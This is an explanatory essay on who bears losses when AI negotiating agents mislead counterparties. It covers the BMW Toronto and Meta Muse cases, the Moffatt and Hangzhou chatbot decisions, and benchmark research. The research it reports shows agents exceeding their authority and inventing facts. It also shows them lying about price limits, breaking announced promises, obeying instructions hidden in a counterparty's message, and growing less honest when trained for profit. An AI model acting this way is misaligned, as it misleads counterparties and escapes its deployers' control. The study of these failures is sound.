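# Who pays when a deal collapses after someone relied on an AI agent's word

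## What is lost when a deal fails after an AI agent has spoken?

Pre-contractual liability is the responsibility that one party to a negotiation can owe the other when talks end without a contract. By default, either side may leave and each pays its own costs. Legal systems make exceptions when one side said something that led the other to spend money or give up another offer, but they disagree about how wide those exceptions should be. This old problem has taken a new form because businesses and private people now let AI agents negotiate for them. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and can send messages or make offers without a person approving each one. Its deployer is the business or person it negotiates for, its developer is the company that made the model or the agent software, and the counterparty is the person, business or other AI agent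 on the opposite side.

In 2026 the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported on a dispute of this kind at BMW Toronto, a car dealership. Zack Giacomelli had bought a used 2021 BMW X3 there in 2023. The car developed serious faults, and he asked whether the dealership would buy it back. According to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, he then got a text from "Quinn from BMW Toronto" confirming the balance on his car loan and offering C$27,162.79, exactly what he owed.

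Giacomelli asked for slightly more, making a counteroffer that Jalopnik gives as 28,500 dollars and The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* gives as 28,000. Quinn answered that the figure sounded reasonable, said "the team" would consider it, and proposed a time to meet: "Let's lock in today at 3:30." Moments later, a salesperson phoned to withdraw the offer, explaining that Quinn was a chatbot and had made an error. Giacomelli had not known that he was texting with software, as Edelstein (2026) recounts in *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*. The dealership was willing to pay at most 20,000 dollars.

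After CBC got in touch, the dealership reinstated the 27,162.79. Its sales manager, Scott Shadbolt, said a human employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to treat the loan balance as the dealership's price. He added that Quinn was programmed only to relay buy-back offers that people had set, not to negotiate on its own. Quinn still counts as an AI agent in the sense above because it gave a customer a price, responded to his counteroffer and booked a meeting. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026) observes that it apparently did so without an adequate human check.

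No court decided whether Giacomelli had a contract, and opinions differ. The UCDA, an Ontario association of used-car dealers, thinks there was none. Its *IS AN AI CHATBOT AN OMVIC SALESPERSON?* points out that a counteroffer rejects the original offer, that a party can generally revoke an offer before the other side accepts it, and that the parties never signed the written contract that Ontario law requires. A lawyer consulted by CBC said it was reasonable for the customer to think there was an agreement, since the chatbot had set up a meeting to "lock in" the deal. The association speaks for dealers, but its point about counteroffers is orthodox common law. Its argument is weaker when applied to what Quinn wrote afterwards. "Sounds reasonable", followed by an appointment, can count as acceptance, though the mention of a team that still had to look at the figure suggests otherwise.

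If there was no contract, Giacomelli had lost a good bargain that he thought was his, worth $7,162.79 more than the dealership's real offer. The published accounts mention no money he spent because of Quinn's texts and no rival buyer he turned away. If he had put down a deposit on another car before the phone call, he would have had a second complaint, that he had spent money relying on the texts.

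### What negotiating agents now do

Quinn's job was to pass on prices, but other agents have the authority to bargain. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators to make binding supplier deals in volumes no human team could manage, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Walmart's agents, which come from a company called Pactum, discuss payment terms and price discounts with suppliers. Procurement Magazine (2026) describes Pactum's agents as doing the whole job, from spotting an opportunity to closing the deal.

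The way these agents talk affects how much their counterparties rely on them. PYMNTS also describes a competition, led by MIT researchers, in which AI agents negotiated with each other more than 180,000 times. Warm agents consistently did better than cold ones, and opposing agents routinely walked away from one whose designer had told it that only winning mattered. These results may not apply to human suppliers, since the agents were negotiating only with each other. But they give developers a commercial reason to build reassuring agents, and a reassuring message is the sort that gets a supplier to start work early.

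Consumers have agents too. In July 2025, the American company CarEdge launched one that haggles with car dealers. Canadian Auto Dealer's *The buyer brings backup* (2026) explains that once the buyer picks a vehicle, the agent creates a throwaway email address and phone number, writes to several dealerships and negotiates the full price, including fees. The buyer can review every message or, in CarEdge's words, "let it run on autopilot". The company reports more than 137,000 negotiation sessions and over a million messages to dealers, but nobody has audited these figures. Because the dealership never gets the buyer's real contact details, a dealer who held a car back because of what the agent wrote, and lost another sale as a result, might have trouble even finding the buyer.

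Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, works for sellers as well as buyers. Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let it handle the sale of a used keyboard on Facebook Marketplace as an experiment. Sataua's *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (2026) reports that Muse accepted a buyer's offer, gave out Robb's home address and arranged a pickup, all without his knowledge. When the buyer arrived, Muse sent an automated "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was out. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026).

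The asking price was only 15 Canadian dollars, but the case makes a useful companion to Giacomelli's. A Chinese account of the messages, 华尔街见闻's *让AI卖个70元的键盘，结果它把陌生人招上门了！*, has Robb apologising later that evening and telling the buyer that the keyboard was still there if he wanted to come another day. The buyer, who had driven for half an hour, refused to make the trip again. So the bargain remained open to him, and what he had lost was an evening. Giacomelli lost a bargain and, as far as anyone has reported, no outlay. (Robb and his buyer may well have had a contract, since Muse accepted the offer. The drive was wasted either way.)

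### From enquiry to contract

Lawyers find it useful to split a negotiation into stages because a party becomes less free to leave as the talks go on. The messages in the table might come from an AI agent acting for a manufacturer that needs metal brackets.

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Enquiry | One side asks about price, quantity or delivery | "Could you make 50,000 brackets by June?" |
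| Assurance | One side encourages the other to prepare, wait or stop looking elsewhere | "You are our first choice. Please keep the slot free." |
| Preliminary agreement | The parties settle some terms and leave others open, often in a letter of intent or term sheet | "We agree on price and quantity. Warranty terms to follow." |
| Offer | One side proposes terms complete enough that a "yes" would close the deal | "50,000 brackets on the attached terms. Please reply by Friday." |
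| Contract | The other side accepts, and both are bound | "Accepted." |

Real negotiations skip stages and go back to earlier ones. Quinn went straight from an enquiry to an offer, and its response to the counteroffer looks more like an assurance than anything further down the table. Human negotiators tend to mark each new stage, for example by following a friendly phone call with a letter and then having somebody senior sign something. An agent can go through every stage in one text thread within minutes, in the same tone throughout, so the reader has fewer clues about which messages to rely on.

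Contract law on its own offers little help to someone who loses money before a contract is formed, because a claim for breach requires a contract. Tort, the law of civil wrongs, does not reliably help either. Courts in many countries are wary of claims for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property, and money wasted on a failed negotiation is nearly always of that sort.

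Sensible businesses often wait for a signature before they spend, but some work takes months. A buyer who wants parts in June may need the supplier to begin in February, while the lawyers are still arguing about warranties, and starting early can suit both of them. If the supplier always bears the loss when talks fail, it will hold back or raise its price to cover the risk, and a careless or dishonest buyer can encourage it to spend at no cost to itself. If every encouraging message were binding instead, buyers could no longer compare suppliers frankly, and parties would find themselves in contracts whose terms they had never settled. Most legal systems fall between these two rules, with doctrines that leave the parties free to walk away but sometimes make one of them pay for how it behaved beforehand.

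### Representations, promises and two measures of loss

Those doctrines depend on what kind of statement the counterparty relied on. A representation is a statement of fact or of present intention, such as "our board has approved the budget" or "we intend to order from you". A promise, such as "we will order from you", is a commitment about the future. Someone who complains of a representation must show that it was false when the message went out, for instance because the board had approved nothing. A promise is not true or false when it is made, so the dispute is over whether it was later kept, and whether the law should hold anyone to words that never became part of a contract.

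Statements of intention can be hard to classify as true or false. A buyer who says "we intend to order" is lying if it has already chosen another seller, but not if it changes its mind a week later. The classification is harder when an AI agent writes the sentence, because the intention it describes is the deployer's, and the deployer may not have formed one.

The loss comes in two measures. Reliance loss is what the counterparty lost by acting on a statement, measured against its position had nobody made the statement. Civil lawyers, who work in the tradition of the French and German codes, call it the negative interest. Expectation loss, their positive interest, is what the counterparty lost because the parties did not make and perform the contract. Write N for the counterparty's financial position had it never heard the statement, P for its position had the contract gone through, and A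 for its actual position after the talks have failed. Then:

reliance loss = N − A

expectation loss = P − A

Giacomelli's N and A were about the same, so his reliance loss was close to zero, while his expectation loss was $7,162.79. The man who drove to Robb's building would otherwise have spent an ordinary evening at home, so that evening is his N.

Expectation loss is larger than reliance loss whenever the deal would have left the counterparty better off than if it had never heard the statement, which is normally why it wanted the deal. But a supplier that underpriced its work could have lost money on the contract, and would then receive more if compensated for its reliance loss. The gap also narrows in a busy market, because N includes whatever other business the counterparty would have done. A supplier that turned away an equally profitable customer has a reliance loss as large as its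 expectation loss.

Both measures compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, but they differ in how much guesswork that takes. The supplier can prove its spending with invoices. The loss from an order it refused is harder to prove, because it has to show that the other customer would have gone ahead. The lost profit on the failed deal can be the hardest to prove, especially if the talks broke off at the assurance stage, before the parties had agreed a price.

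### Where the loss can fall

Unless some rule moves it, the loss stays with the counterparty, who spent money or turned away another customer. A court can shift the loss to the deployer only if it first treats the AI agent's statement as the deployer's own, a legal step called attribution. The deployer may then try to recover from the developer by arguing that the software was at fault. Any of the three may have insurance that covers such losses. These outcomes can also combine, with the counterparty bearing part of the loss because it was too trusting and the deployer paying the rest.

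In the Toronto car dispute, the dealership paid because a journalist called. Shadbolt's explanation shows that fault could have been hard to assign if the dealership had fought. An employee communicated badly, the chatbot misread a number, and somebody had set up a system in which a misread number could reach a customer as an offer. Responsibility for the keyboard sale is also unclear. Robb had switched on a setting for standing replies but expected Muse to ask again before anyone visited, and Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, found it unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted within them. Robb and the buyer eventually made amends, and Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong.

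### The tooling order

Both of those cases involved small sums and were over within days. A business dispute can involve far more money. An invented example lets us compare how different rules would treat the same facts.

A manufacturer's AI agent is negotiating with a supplier for a part made to the manufacturer's own design. The supplier would first have to make the tooling, which is the moulds and fixtures that shape the part. Before there is a contract, the agent writes, "the order is yours, start tooling". The first half of the message could be a representation that the buyer has made its choice, or a promise that a contract will follow. In the second half, the agent is asking the supplier to spend money.

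The supplier starts work and spends 120,000 on the tooling, of which it can recover 30,000. It also refuses another customer's order, which would have brought it 40,000 in profit. Then the buyer declines to go ahead, and no contract follows. The deal would have earned the supplier 150,000 after all costs, including the tooling.

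## How often do AI agents say things in negotiation that their deployers will not honour?

The supplier in the tooling example started work because an AI agent wrote "the order is yours, start tooling". How far it should have trusted that message depends partly on how often deployers fail to honour such assurances. Since 2025, researchers have run well over 100,000 negotiations between AI agents. Most of these researchers recorded prices and closed deals. None of the experiments below counted broken assurances directly, but several report rates for similar failures.

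An agent's message can let the counterparty down in four ways, and the manufacturer's agent could commit any of them.

| Kind of failure | What the agent writes | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "Our board approved the budget on Monday." | The agent has no record of any approval |
| Offer beyond authority | "We accept your price of 900,000." | The deployer told the agent to ask before going above 800,000 |
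| False statement made for advantage | "Another supplier will start tomorrow if you don't." | There is no other supplier, and the message is a bluff to hurry the reader |
| Overtaken assurance | "The order is yours, start tooling." | True on Monday, but on Thursday the deployer cancels the product |

Real cases can fall into two rows at once. According to the dealership, BMW Toronto's chatbot mistook a loan balance for an approved price, so its text contained both a factual error and an offer nobody had authorised.

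*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) comes closest to covering all four. Liu built a benchmark in which an AI agent negotiates for a person over refunds, medical bills, deposits, second-hand sales and the like. A script plays the person and gives the agent two figures. The agent may accept anything at or above the higher figure without asking, must never go below the lower one, and must check with the person about any offer in between. A second script plays the counterparty, using one of seven tactics that range from plain cooperation to a lowball opening. Liu tested seventeen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 1,435 scenarios each.

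In 48% of the agreements these models reached, the agent breached at least one duty to the person it represented. That figure is a poor guide to the counterparty's risk because the most common breach in 13 of the 17 models was revealing that person's limit to the other side, which costs the deployer money but misleads no one. The separate rates for each kind of breach are more useful.

### Invented facts

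Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) contains a small, clear example of an agent making things up. In December 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long market in which agents running on its Claude models traded for 69 employees without asking them to approve anything. In the version of the market that counted, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. During a long exchange about spending a day with somebody's dog, one agent excused its slow reply by saying that life had been busy "with moving into my new place", and added that it now had "a whole conversation-starting chair situation". Anthropic describes these details as confabulated and suspects that the model was playing the part of a human chatting online.

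The invention caused no loss, and the dog's day out went ahead. But a made-up excuse for delay can keep a supplier waiting, and an agent with the same habit could falsely say "our lawyers are finishing their review." Anthropic noted the risk for real deployments but did not count how many of the market's messages contained inventions.

One likely cause is that agents know little about the people they speak for. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees' agents traded books after each agent learned its owner's tastes from a chat of about five minutes. The agents ranked pairs of books the way their owners did 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because of what the agents did not know, and much less because of how they traded. An agent that lacks information can ask for it, stay vague, or say something plausible without knowing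 whether it is true.

A more direct way to measure how often models fill gaps by guessing is to quiz them. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks leading models factual questions. Of the questions a model does not get right, its guessing rate is the share it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer.

It would be a mistake to take a model's guessing rate for the share of facts that it misstates in a negotiation. For a start, the rate leaves out every question the model answers correctly. If c is the share it gets right and g is the guessing rate, then the share of all questions that it answers wrongly is

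g × (1 − c)

A model that answered 70% of the quiz correctly and guessed on half of the rest would get 15% of the quiz wrong. If it guessed on 4% of the rest, it would get about 1% wrong.

Even the corrected figure does not carry over to negotiation, because the facts differ. Quiz writers choose hard questions with published answers. The facts that matter in a negotiation are usually in the deployer's files, where a well-connected agent can look them up, or concern the deployer's intentions, which may not be written down anywhere. A negotiation also contains many statements. If each had an independent 1% chance of being false, a conversation of 40 statements would contain at least one false one about a third of the time. The rate per negotiation could therefore be well above or well below the quiz rate.

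Liu found that in 0 to 27% of negotiation episodes, depending on the model, the agent asked its own principal to approve an amount that the counterparty had not offered. Without one outlier, gpt-oss-20b, the top of the range drops to 7%. Not all of these requests were errors, since some asked for permission to make a counter-proposal, and they went to the deployer's side rather than to the counterparty. A supplier would most like to know how often agents make false claims to the counterparty. Liu wrote a procedure for judging such claims but did not use it for the published results.

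### Offers beyond authority

The evidence is better here because a script can check whether an agent followed its instructions. Liu found that agents took a step reserved for the principal in 2 to 23% of episodes, depending on the model, with an unweighted average of about 12%. They either accepted an offer in the range where they had to ask first, without asking, or handed over a document without the required consent. The rate for unauthorised agreements alone is therefore somewhat lower. Agents broke the absolute limit less often. Fifteen of the 17 models did so in 6% of episodes or fewer, while two very small models did so in 13% and 26%.

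Most of these agents kept to a price floor fairly well but were worse at stopping to ask for approval. An absurdly low price might make a buyer suspicious, but a price slightly inside the range where the agent should have asked looks sensible and gives the buyer no warning. A simple rule-based program that Liu wrote for comparison committed no authority breaches and handled 92% of scenarios correctly, compared with 75% for the best language model. The program had only the information available to the models, so the models' breaches were avoidable.

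An older experiment supports the same conclusion. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, at five budget levels, for a total of 20,250 negotiations. Depending on the model, buyer agents went over budget in 0.36% to 11.76% of cases, and seller agents sold below cost in 0.31% to 7.91%. GPT-3.5 and a small Qwen model did worst, while most of the stronger models stayed under 3% on both measures.

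These rates depend heavily on how the researchers set the budgets. When the buyer could afford the retail price, no agent overspent. The lowest budget was only 80% of the seller's cost, so any deal had to break one side's limit, and at that level the small Qwen model sold at a loss almost 18.5% of the time. Deployers should therefore see fewer breaches than the averages suggest if their agents have room to bargain, and more if the budget is unrealistic. The cost figures were also only estimates, made by GPT-4o. All nine models are well behind current ones, and Liu tested newer models but not the leading commercial systems. How often those systems exceed their authority is therefore unknown, though it would be odd if they did worse than GPT-3.5.

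People can push an agent much further than a scripted opponent does. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts how journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* talked a shopkeeping agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. The category is harder to apply to shop agents. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small office store and set the prices itself. An agent with that power may be acting within its authority when it gives something away, even if its owner never wanted it to. The same goes for the Project Deal agent that bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

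Liu also tested a cruder form of manipulation, hiding an instruction in the counterparty's message. Agents obeyed in 5 to 57% of the episodes where the instruction reached them, either by revealing identity details or by accepting a deal that needed approval. No other tactic raised the breach rate as much. But a counterparty that planted the instruction, or talked a chatbot into giving it a games console as a joke, has weak grounds to complain when the deployer refuses to deliver. Liu's averages include such episodes, which an estimate of the risk to honest counterparties should leave out.

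### False statements made for advantage

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, looked for deception in bargaining over cheap goods such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each played both buyer and seller. In each round, both sides submitted a price and a message, and once the buyer's bid reached the seller's ask, the deal closed at the midpoint between the two prices. The researchers varied who knew the other side's price limit and ran 80 negotiations per model in each of four conditions.

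GPT-5.2, itself one of the five bargaining models, then scored how honest each agent had been about its own limit. An outright lie scored 0, a misleading but technically true claim 1, and withholding information without lying 2. The top score, 4, was for being fully helpful even against the agent's own interest. When one agent knew both limits and the other did not, the better-informed agent averaged between 1.01 and 1.26, whichever model played it. Most of the messages misled without quite lying, although a second judge, GLM 5.2, found outright lies more often. In one transcript a Claude Opus 4.7 seller stated a minimum price about a dollar above its real one. (The researchers add that words like "lying" are metaphors here and do not attribute real intentions to the software.)

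A deployer can easily honour the kind of falsehood these scores measure. If a seller's agent overstates the seller's lowest price by a dollar, the seller will gladly sell at the stated price. The buyer overpays, but the deal doesn't collapse and no preparation is wasted. The lies that would hurt the supplier in the tooling example are about the deal itself, such as claiming a rival that doesn't exist or an intention to order that the buyer doesn't have. Miceli-Barone and colleagues scored only claims about price limits, so their results make other lies more plausible but don't show how common they are.

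Evidence is mixed on whether lying helps an agent get a better deal. In this experiment it did not, and the agent that knew less usually got more than half of the gains, apparently because it opened with tougher offers. In *PieArena* (2026), which set different models against each other in three scenarios, agents that lied more than their opponents took a larger share of the gains, by 3.23 percentage points for each unit of difference in lie rates. The lies may not have caused this, since better negotiators may simply lie more. Lie rates also varied widely between model families, so a counterparty's risk depends on which model the deployer has chosen, which the counterparty will rarely know.

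Training for profit seems to make agents less honest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues further trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rewarding it only for its own gains from trade. Its honesty score fell by 0.35 when trained as a buyer and by as much as 0.72 when trained as a seller, although nothing in the reward favoured deception. They trained only one model this way, and it is weak by current standards, but developers of negotiating agents have an obvious reason to optimise for good prices.

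In *Evolving Deception* (2026), two bidder agents compete for a job, and a client agent picks the winner from the transcript alone, partly by whether each bidder explicitly promised to meet the requirements. No one checks whether the bidders could keep those promises. A buyer that compares suppliers' agents by their messages creates much the same incentive to overpromise.

### Assurances overtaken by a later decision

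An agent can avoid all of these faults and still write "the order is yours" three days before its deployer changes its mind. Liu tested part of this problem by having the simulated person tighten the limit at the third turn, while talks were still going on, in 30% of the situations. Of the agreements reached after the change, 15% fell below the current limit. Most of those, 13% of the total, would have been acceptable under the old limit, so the agents were still following instructions that no longer applied.

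That rate measures only whether the agent adjusts its own later conduct after the deployer changes its mind. The supplier cares more about whether the agent tells it that an earlier message no longer holds, which none of Liu's measures covers. The test also lasts at most ten turns, and the new instruction arrives in the same conversation. In a business, the decision may come weeks later, from people who have never read the agent's messages and do not know that a supplier is acting on them.

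Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, report a much higher figure, which should be read with caution. They tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six classic games. In one, each player decides how many fish to take from a shared lake that collapses if the group takes too many. In every game, players announce a move publicly, then choose their real move privately. The models departed from the announced move in 56.6% of scenarios, and in most of those cases their written reasoning showed no awareness of breaking a promise.

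The researchers, however, assigned these promises to the models so that every model would face the same temptations, and breaking one carried no penalty. They argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own as well. They may be right, but a model that has itself written "I will take two fish" might be more likely to keep its word, and the experiment did not test this. Nothing changed between the promise and the move, so no later decision had superseded the promise.

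The set-up does resemble a deployer's position in one respect, since a manager who finds that an AI agent has told a supplier to start tooling is also choosing whether to keep a promise somebody else made. Shi and colleagues show that language models often do not keep such a promise when the choice is free and private. Human managers may or may not be more scrupulous. In the tooling example, the manager's choice also decides whether the assurance fails, so no improvement in the agent's honesty would reduce the rate of overtaken assurances to zero.

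### What the experiments leave out

None of these studies reports a reliance loss, and several could not have found one. In the experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, both sides score zero when talks fail, as if they had never met. In the notation used earlier, A equals N, so reliance loss is zero by definition. Zhu and colleagues gave their agents no way to spend money before a deal closed, and the counterparty in Liu's benchmark is a script with nothing at stake. Anthropic promised its employees that they would get to carry out the trades their agents agreed, which ruled out collapsed deals.

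In *Used Car Salesbots?*, one of the sellers trained for profit got buyers to pay, on average, more than the goods were worth to them. This is the closest thing to a measured loss, but those buyers lost money because the deals went through, not because they collapsed.

Larger projects have studied other questions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), an early report on the MIT-led competition, covers about 120,000 negotiations and examines how established principles of negotiation carry over to AI agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, follows consumers' and businesses' agents from search to payment and measures economic gains and weaknesses such as openness to manipulation. Researchers could probably run the missing experiment in either environment by including a supplier agent that can pay to start early or refuse another customer, and a deployer that sometimes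 changes its mind. They could then record what the supplier spent on deals that never closed.

There is just as little evidence comparing agents with people. Liu leaves a study with human counterparties for future work, and Zhu and colleagues also leave tests with people for later. The employees in Project Deal rated their agents' bargains as fair, but they did not negotiate for themselves in a parallel market. People also bluff about their limits, exceed their authority and forget to pass on bad news, so a business that replaces its purchasing staff with an agent cannot tell from this research whether its suppliers will hear more or fewer false assurances. One likely difference is that a single agent with one set of instructions can repeat the same mistake to every supplier, whereas a purchasing team's errors vary from person to person.

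## Whose statement is it when an AI agent makes it?

To decide whether the manufacturer should pay for the supplier's tooling, a court must first decide whether "the order is yours, start tooling" was the manufacturer's own statement. No employee wrote that message, and perhaps no employee saw it until the talks had failed. If a human buyer had sent it, the court would easily attribute it to the manufacturer, because the law of agency has long made companies answer for what their staff tell outsiders in the course of their work. That law does not fit an AI agent, because an agent in law is a person and software is not.

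*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the American definition of agency, in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Software cannot consent. It also owns nothing, so it cannot compensate anyone when it exceeds its authority, whereas a human agent may have to pay personally.

A court could conclude that nobody made the statement. The supplier would then bear its loss however misleading the message was, and any business could escape liability for what it tells people by replacing its sales staff with software. Few lawyers would accept that, so they look for another way to attribute the message to the deployer. Even if they find one, the supplier must still show whatever else its legal system requires for liability, such as a careless falsehood or a promise it could reasonably rely on.

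### Three routes to the deployer

The simplest approach is to treat the AI agent as a tool. A price on a shop's website is the shop's price even if a program put it there overnight, and on this view the same goes for a message from the shop's AI agent. A court only has to ask who was using the software, and needs no theory of what software is. But a deployer doesn't choose an agent's words the way it chooses a price. It supplies a goal and some limits, and the agent composes the message. The argument for holding the deployer to that message is that it put the agent into the conversation and hoped to profit from it, even if the deployer would have written something different.

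Another approach borrows from agency law without claiming that software is an agent. Agency law distinguishes actual from apparent authority. Actual authority covers what the principal, the person the agent works for, has told the agent to do and whatever the agent can reasonably take to be part of the job. In Riedl and Desai's example, an assistant told to send a document overnight may choose the courier, but exceeds that authority by spending $150 when the limit was $100. Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led outsiders to believe. If a company introduces someone as its purchasing manager, a supplier can usually hold the company to the manager's orders, even if a private memo limited the manager to half the amount ordered.

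Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* would apply the same reasoning to customer-service chatbots, which carry the company's branding and work in its official service channel. The chatbot that signed itself "Quinn from BMW Toronto" fits that description well. But the outsider's belief must come from something the principal did, so an agent cannot create its own authority by claiming to have it. If the manufacturer's AI agent writes "I am authorised to place this order", the supplier cannot rely on that sentence alone. An earlier email from the head of purchasing asking the supplier to settle everything with the agent would make the supplier's case much stronger.

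A third possibility comes from section 278 of the German Civil Code, under which a party that owes a duty answers for the fault of the people it uses to perform that duty, as if the fault were its own. German law imposes duties of care on people who enter serious negotiations, even before a contract exists, so an employee who carelessly misleads the other side puts the employer in breach. But section 278 covers persons and their fault, and software cannot be at fault. Applying it to an AI agent by analogy means asking whether a human negotiator who sent the same message would have been at fault. German scholars disagree about whether to do this. Opponents see the AI agent as equipment and ask whether the deployer was careless in choosing, setting up or supervising it.

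For most messages, all three routes lead to the same deployer, so the choice between them matters mainly when the agent does something the deployer had forbidden.

### What the electronic-contracting rules settle

Legislators faced a simpler version of this problem decades ago, when businesses began letting computers place and accept orders. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, addresses it. Under Ohio's version, reproduced in Trellis' *Section 1306.13 Automated transaction contracts terms*, two parties' programs, called "electronic agents", can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. A program and a person can also form one.

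Section 14 defeats the objection that a contract requires a meeting of two human minds. It would help the supplier if the manufacturer's agent had accepted the supplier's offer and the manufacturer then objected that nobody had read the acceptance. But the supplier in the tooling example has only an assurance, and section 14 does not create a claim for money spent in reliance on an assurance.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) went further in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislation adopted in 2024. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions (UNCITRAL, 2025). If they have not agreed on one, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". According to the guide published with the law, courts should identify that person from the circumstances,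 including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who stood to benefit. The person need not have known about the particular message, and a court may not refuse attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

Article 7 also applies to failed negotiations. The guide counts negotiating as part of forming a contract, and explains that the fallback rule says "person" instead of "party" because the rule applies whether or not a contract resulted. In a country that had enacted the article, the supplier could therefore establish that the tooling message was the manufacturer's. The supplier would then have to rely on other law for the consequences of attribution, which the drafters deliberately left out. They describe attribution as ordinarily a "preliminary step" towards liability.

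Under Article 8, which states may omit, the other party may not rely on an AI agent's action if the deployer could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the deployer did not expect it. The drafters were thinking mainly of contracts, and their examples are a party that denies a contract exists, disputes one of its terms or resists a claim for breach. It is unclear whether the article would also block a claim for wasted spending after failed talks. That may seldom matter, since a supplier that should have recognised the message as a mistake would have trouble recovering under most legal systems anyway.

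Attributing words is easier than attributing knowledge or intention. Even if "we intend to order from you" counts as the manufacturer's statement, a court still has to decide what the manufacturer intended. UNCITRAL's drafters discussed a rule for inferring the user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances of its use, but left the question to judges.

Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a version of this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over trading software that had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer knew and foresaw. That approach works when code fixes the program's responses in advance, but no programmer chose the sentence about tooling. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as a sign that the law has not settled how to attribute the conduct of autonomous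 systems.

All these rules can make a business responsible for its software. In April 2025, the European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts model legislation, adopted model rules that start from the opposite situation, in which a consumer deploys a digital assistant to deal with a business (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). According to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 22 limits how far the assistant's actions are attributed to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations.

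If a country enacted that rule, and a malfunctioning assistant asked a car dealer to hold a vehicle, the dealer might turn away another customer and then learn that, legally, the buyer had never made the request. At the rules' launch, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised a similar concern about fairness to traders. She also questioned whether calling the assistant a "tool" departed from agency theory, since the rules gave it so many agent-like features. The same point applies to UNCITRAL's optional Article 8, because a rule that excuses users from some of a tool's actions on the ground that they could not have expected them sets a limit much like the limit of an agent's authority.

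### Two chatbots, two outcomes

Two small disputes, one in Canada and one in China, ended differently for the companies behind the chatbots.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) reports that the site's chatbot said passengers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare if they applied "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". Its answer linked to a page with the real policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but got no refund despite months of emails.

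The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, found that Air Canada had committed negligent misrepresentation, the tort of making a false statement without reasonable care to someone who reasonably relies on it. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but had not explained why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The case became known for the phrase "separate legal entity", which is his paraphrase of the airline's position. He wrote that the chatbot, though interactive, "is still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

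That is the tool route in its simplest form. Rivers found the airline careless because it had not taken reasonable steps to keep the chatbot accurate. He did not ask what authority the chatbot had. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

He put the price of the tickets at C$1,630.36, although the two fares listed in his decision add up to $10 more. The tickets would have cost $979.48 at the bereavement rate. Moffatt received the difference of $650.88, plus interest and tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02.

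*Moffatt* is a weak authority. In a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. The airline did little to test the reasoning. It sent an employee to argue the case, filed a boilerplate denial, and failed to produce the contract terms it was relying on or explain how the chatbot worked. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, regards the decision as an incremental extension of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The chatbot may well have been such a tool, since Moffatt consulted it a few weeks before ChatGPT's release.

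The Chinese dispute did involve a large language model. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot app about applying to a university. The app described a campus that did not exist, stood by the claim when he objected, and offered him 100,000 yuan, about $14,400, if the claim was wrong. When Liang produced the university's admissions information, the app admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for 9,999 yuan, and the court dismissed his claim.

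Some accounts date the ruling to January 2026, when the press reported it, but CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) dates it to December 2025, citing the court's announcement of 29 December. The court had not published the judgment itself by February 2026, so outsiders knew the reasoning from summaries.

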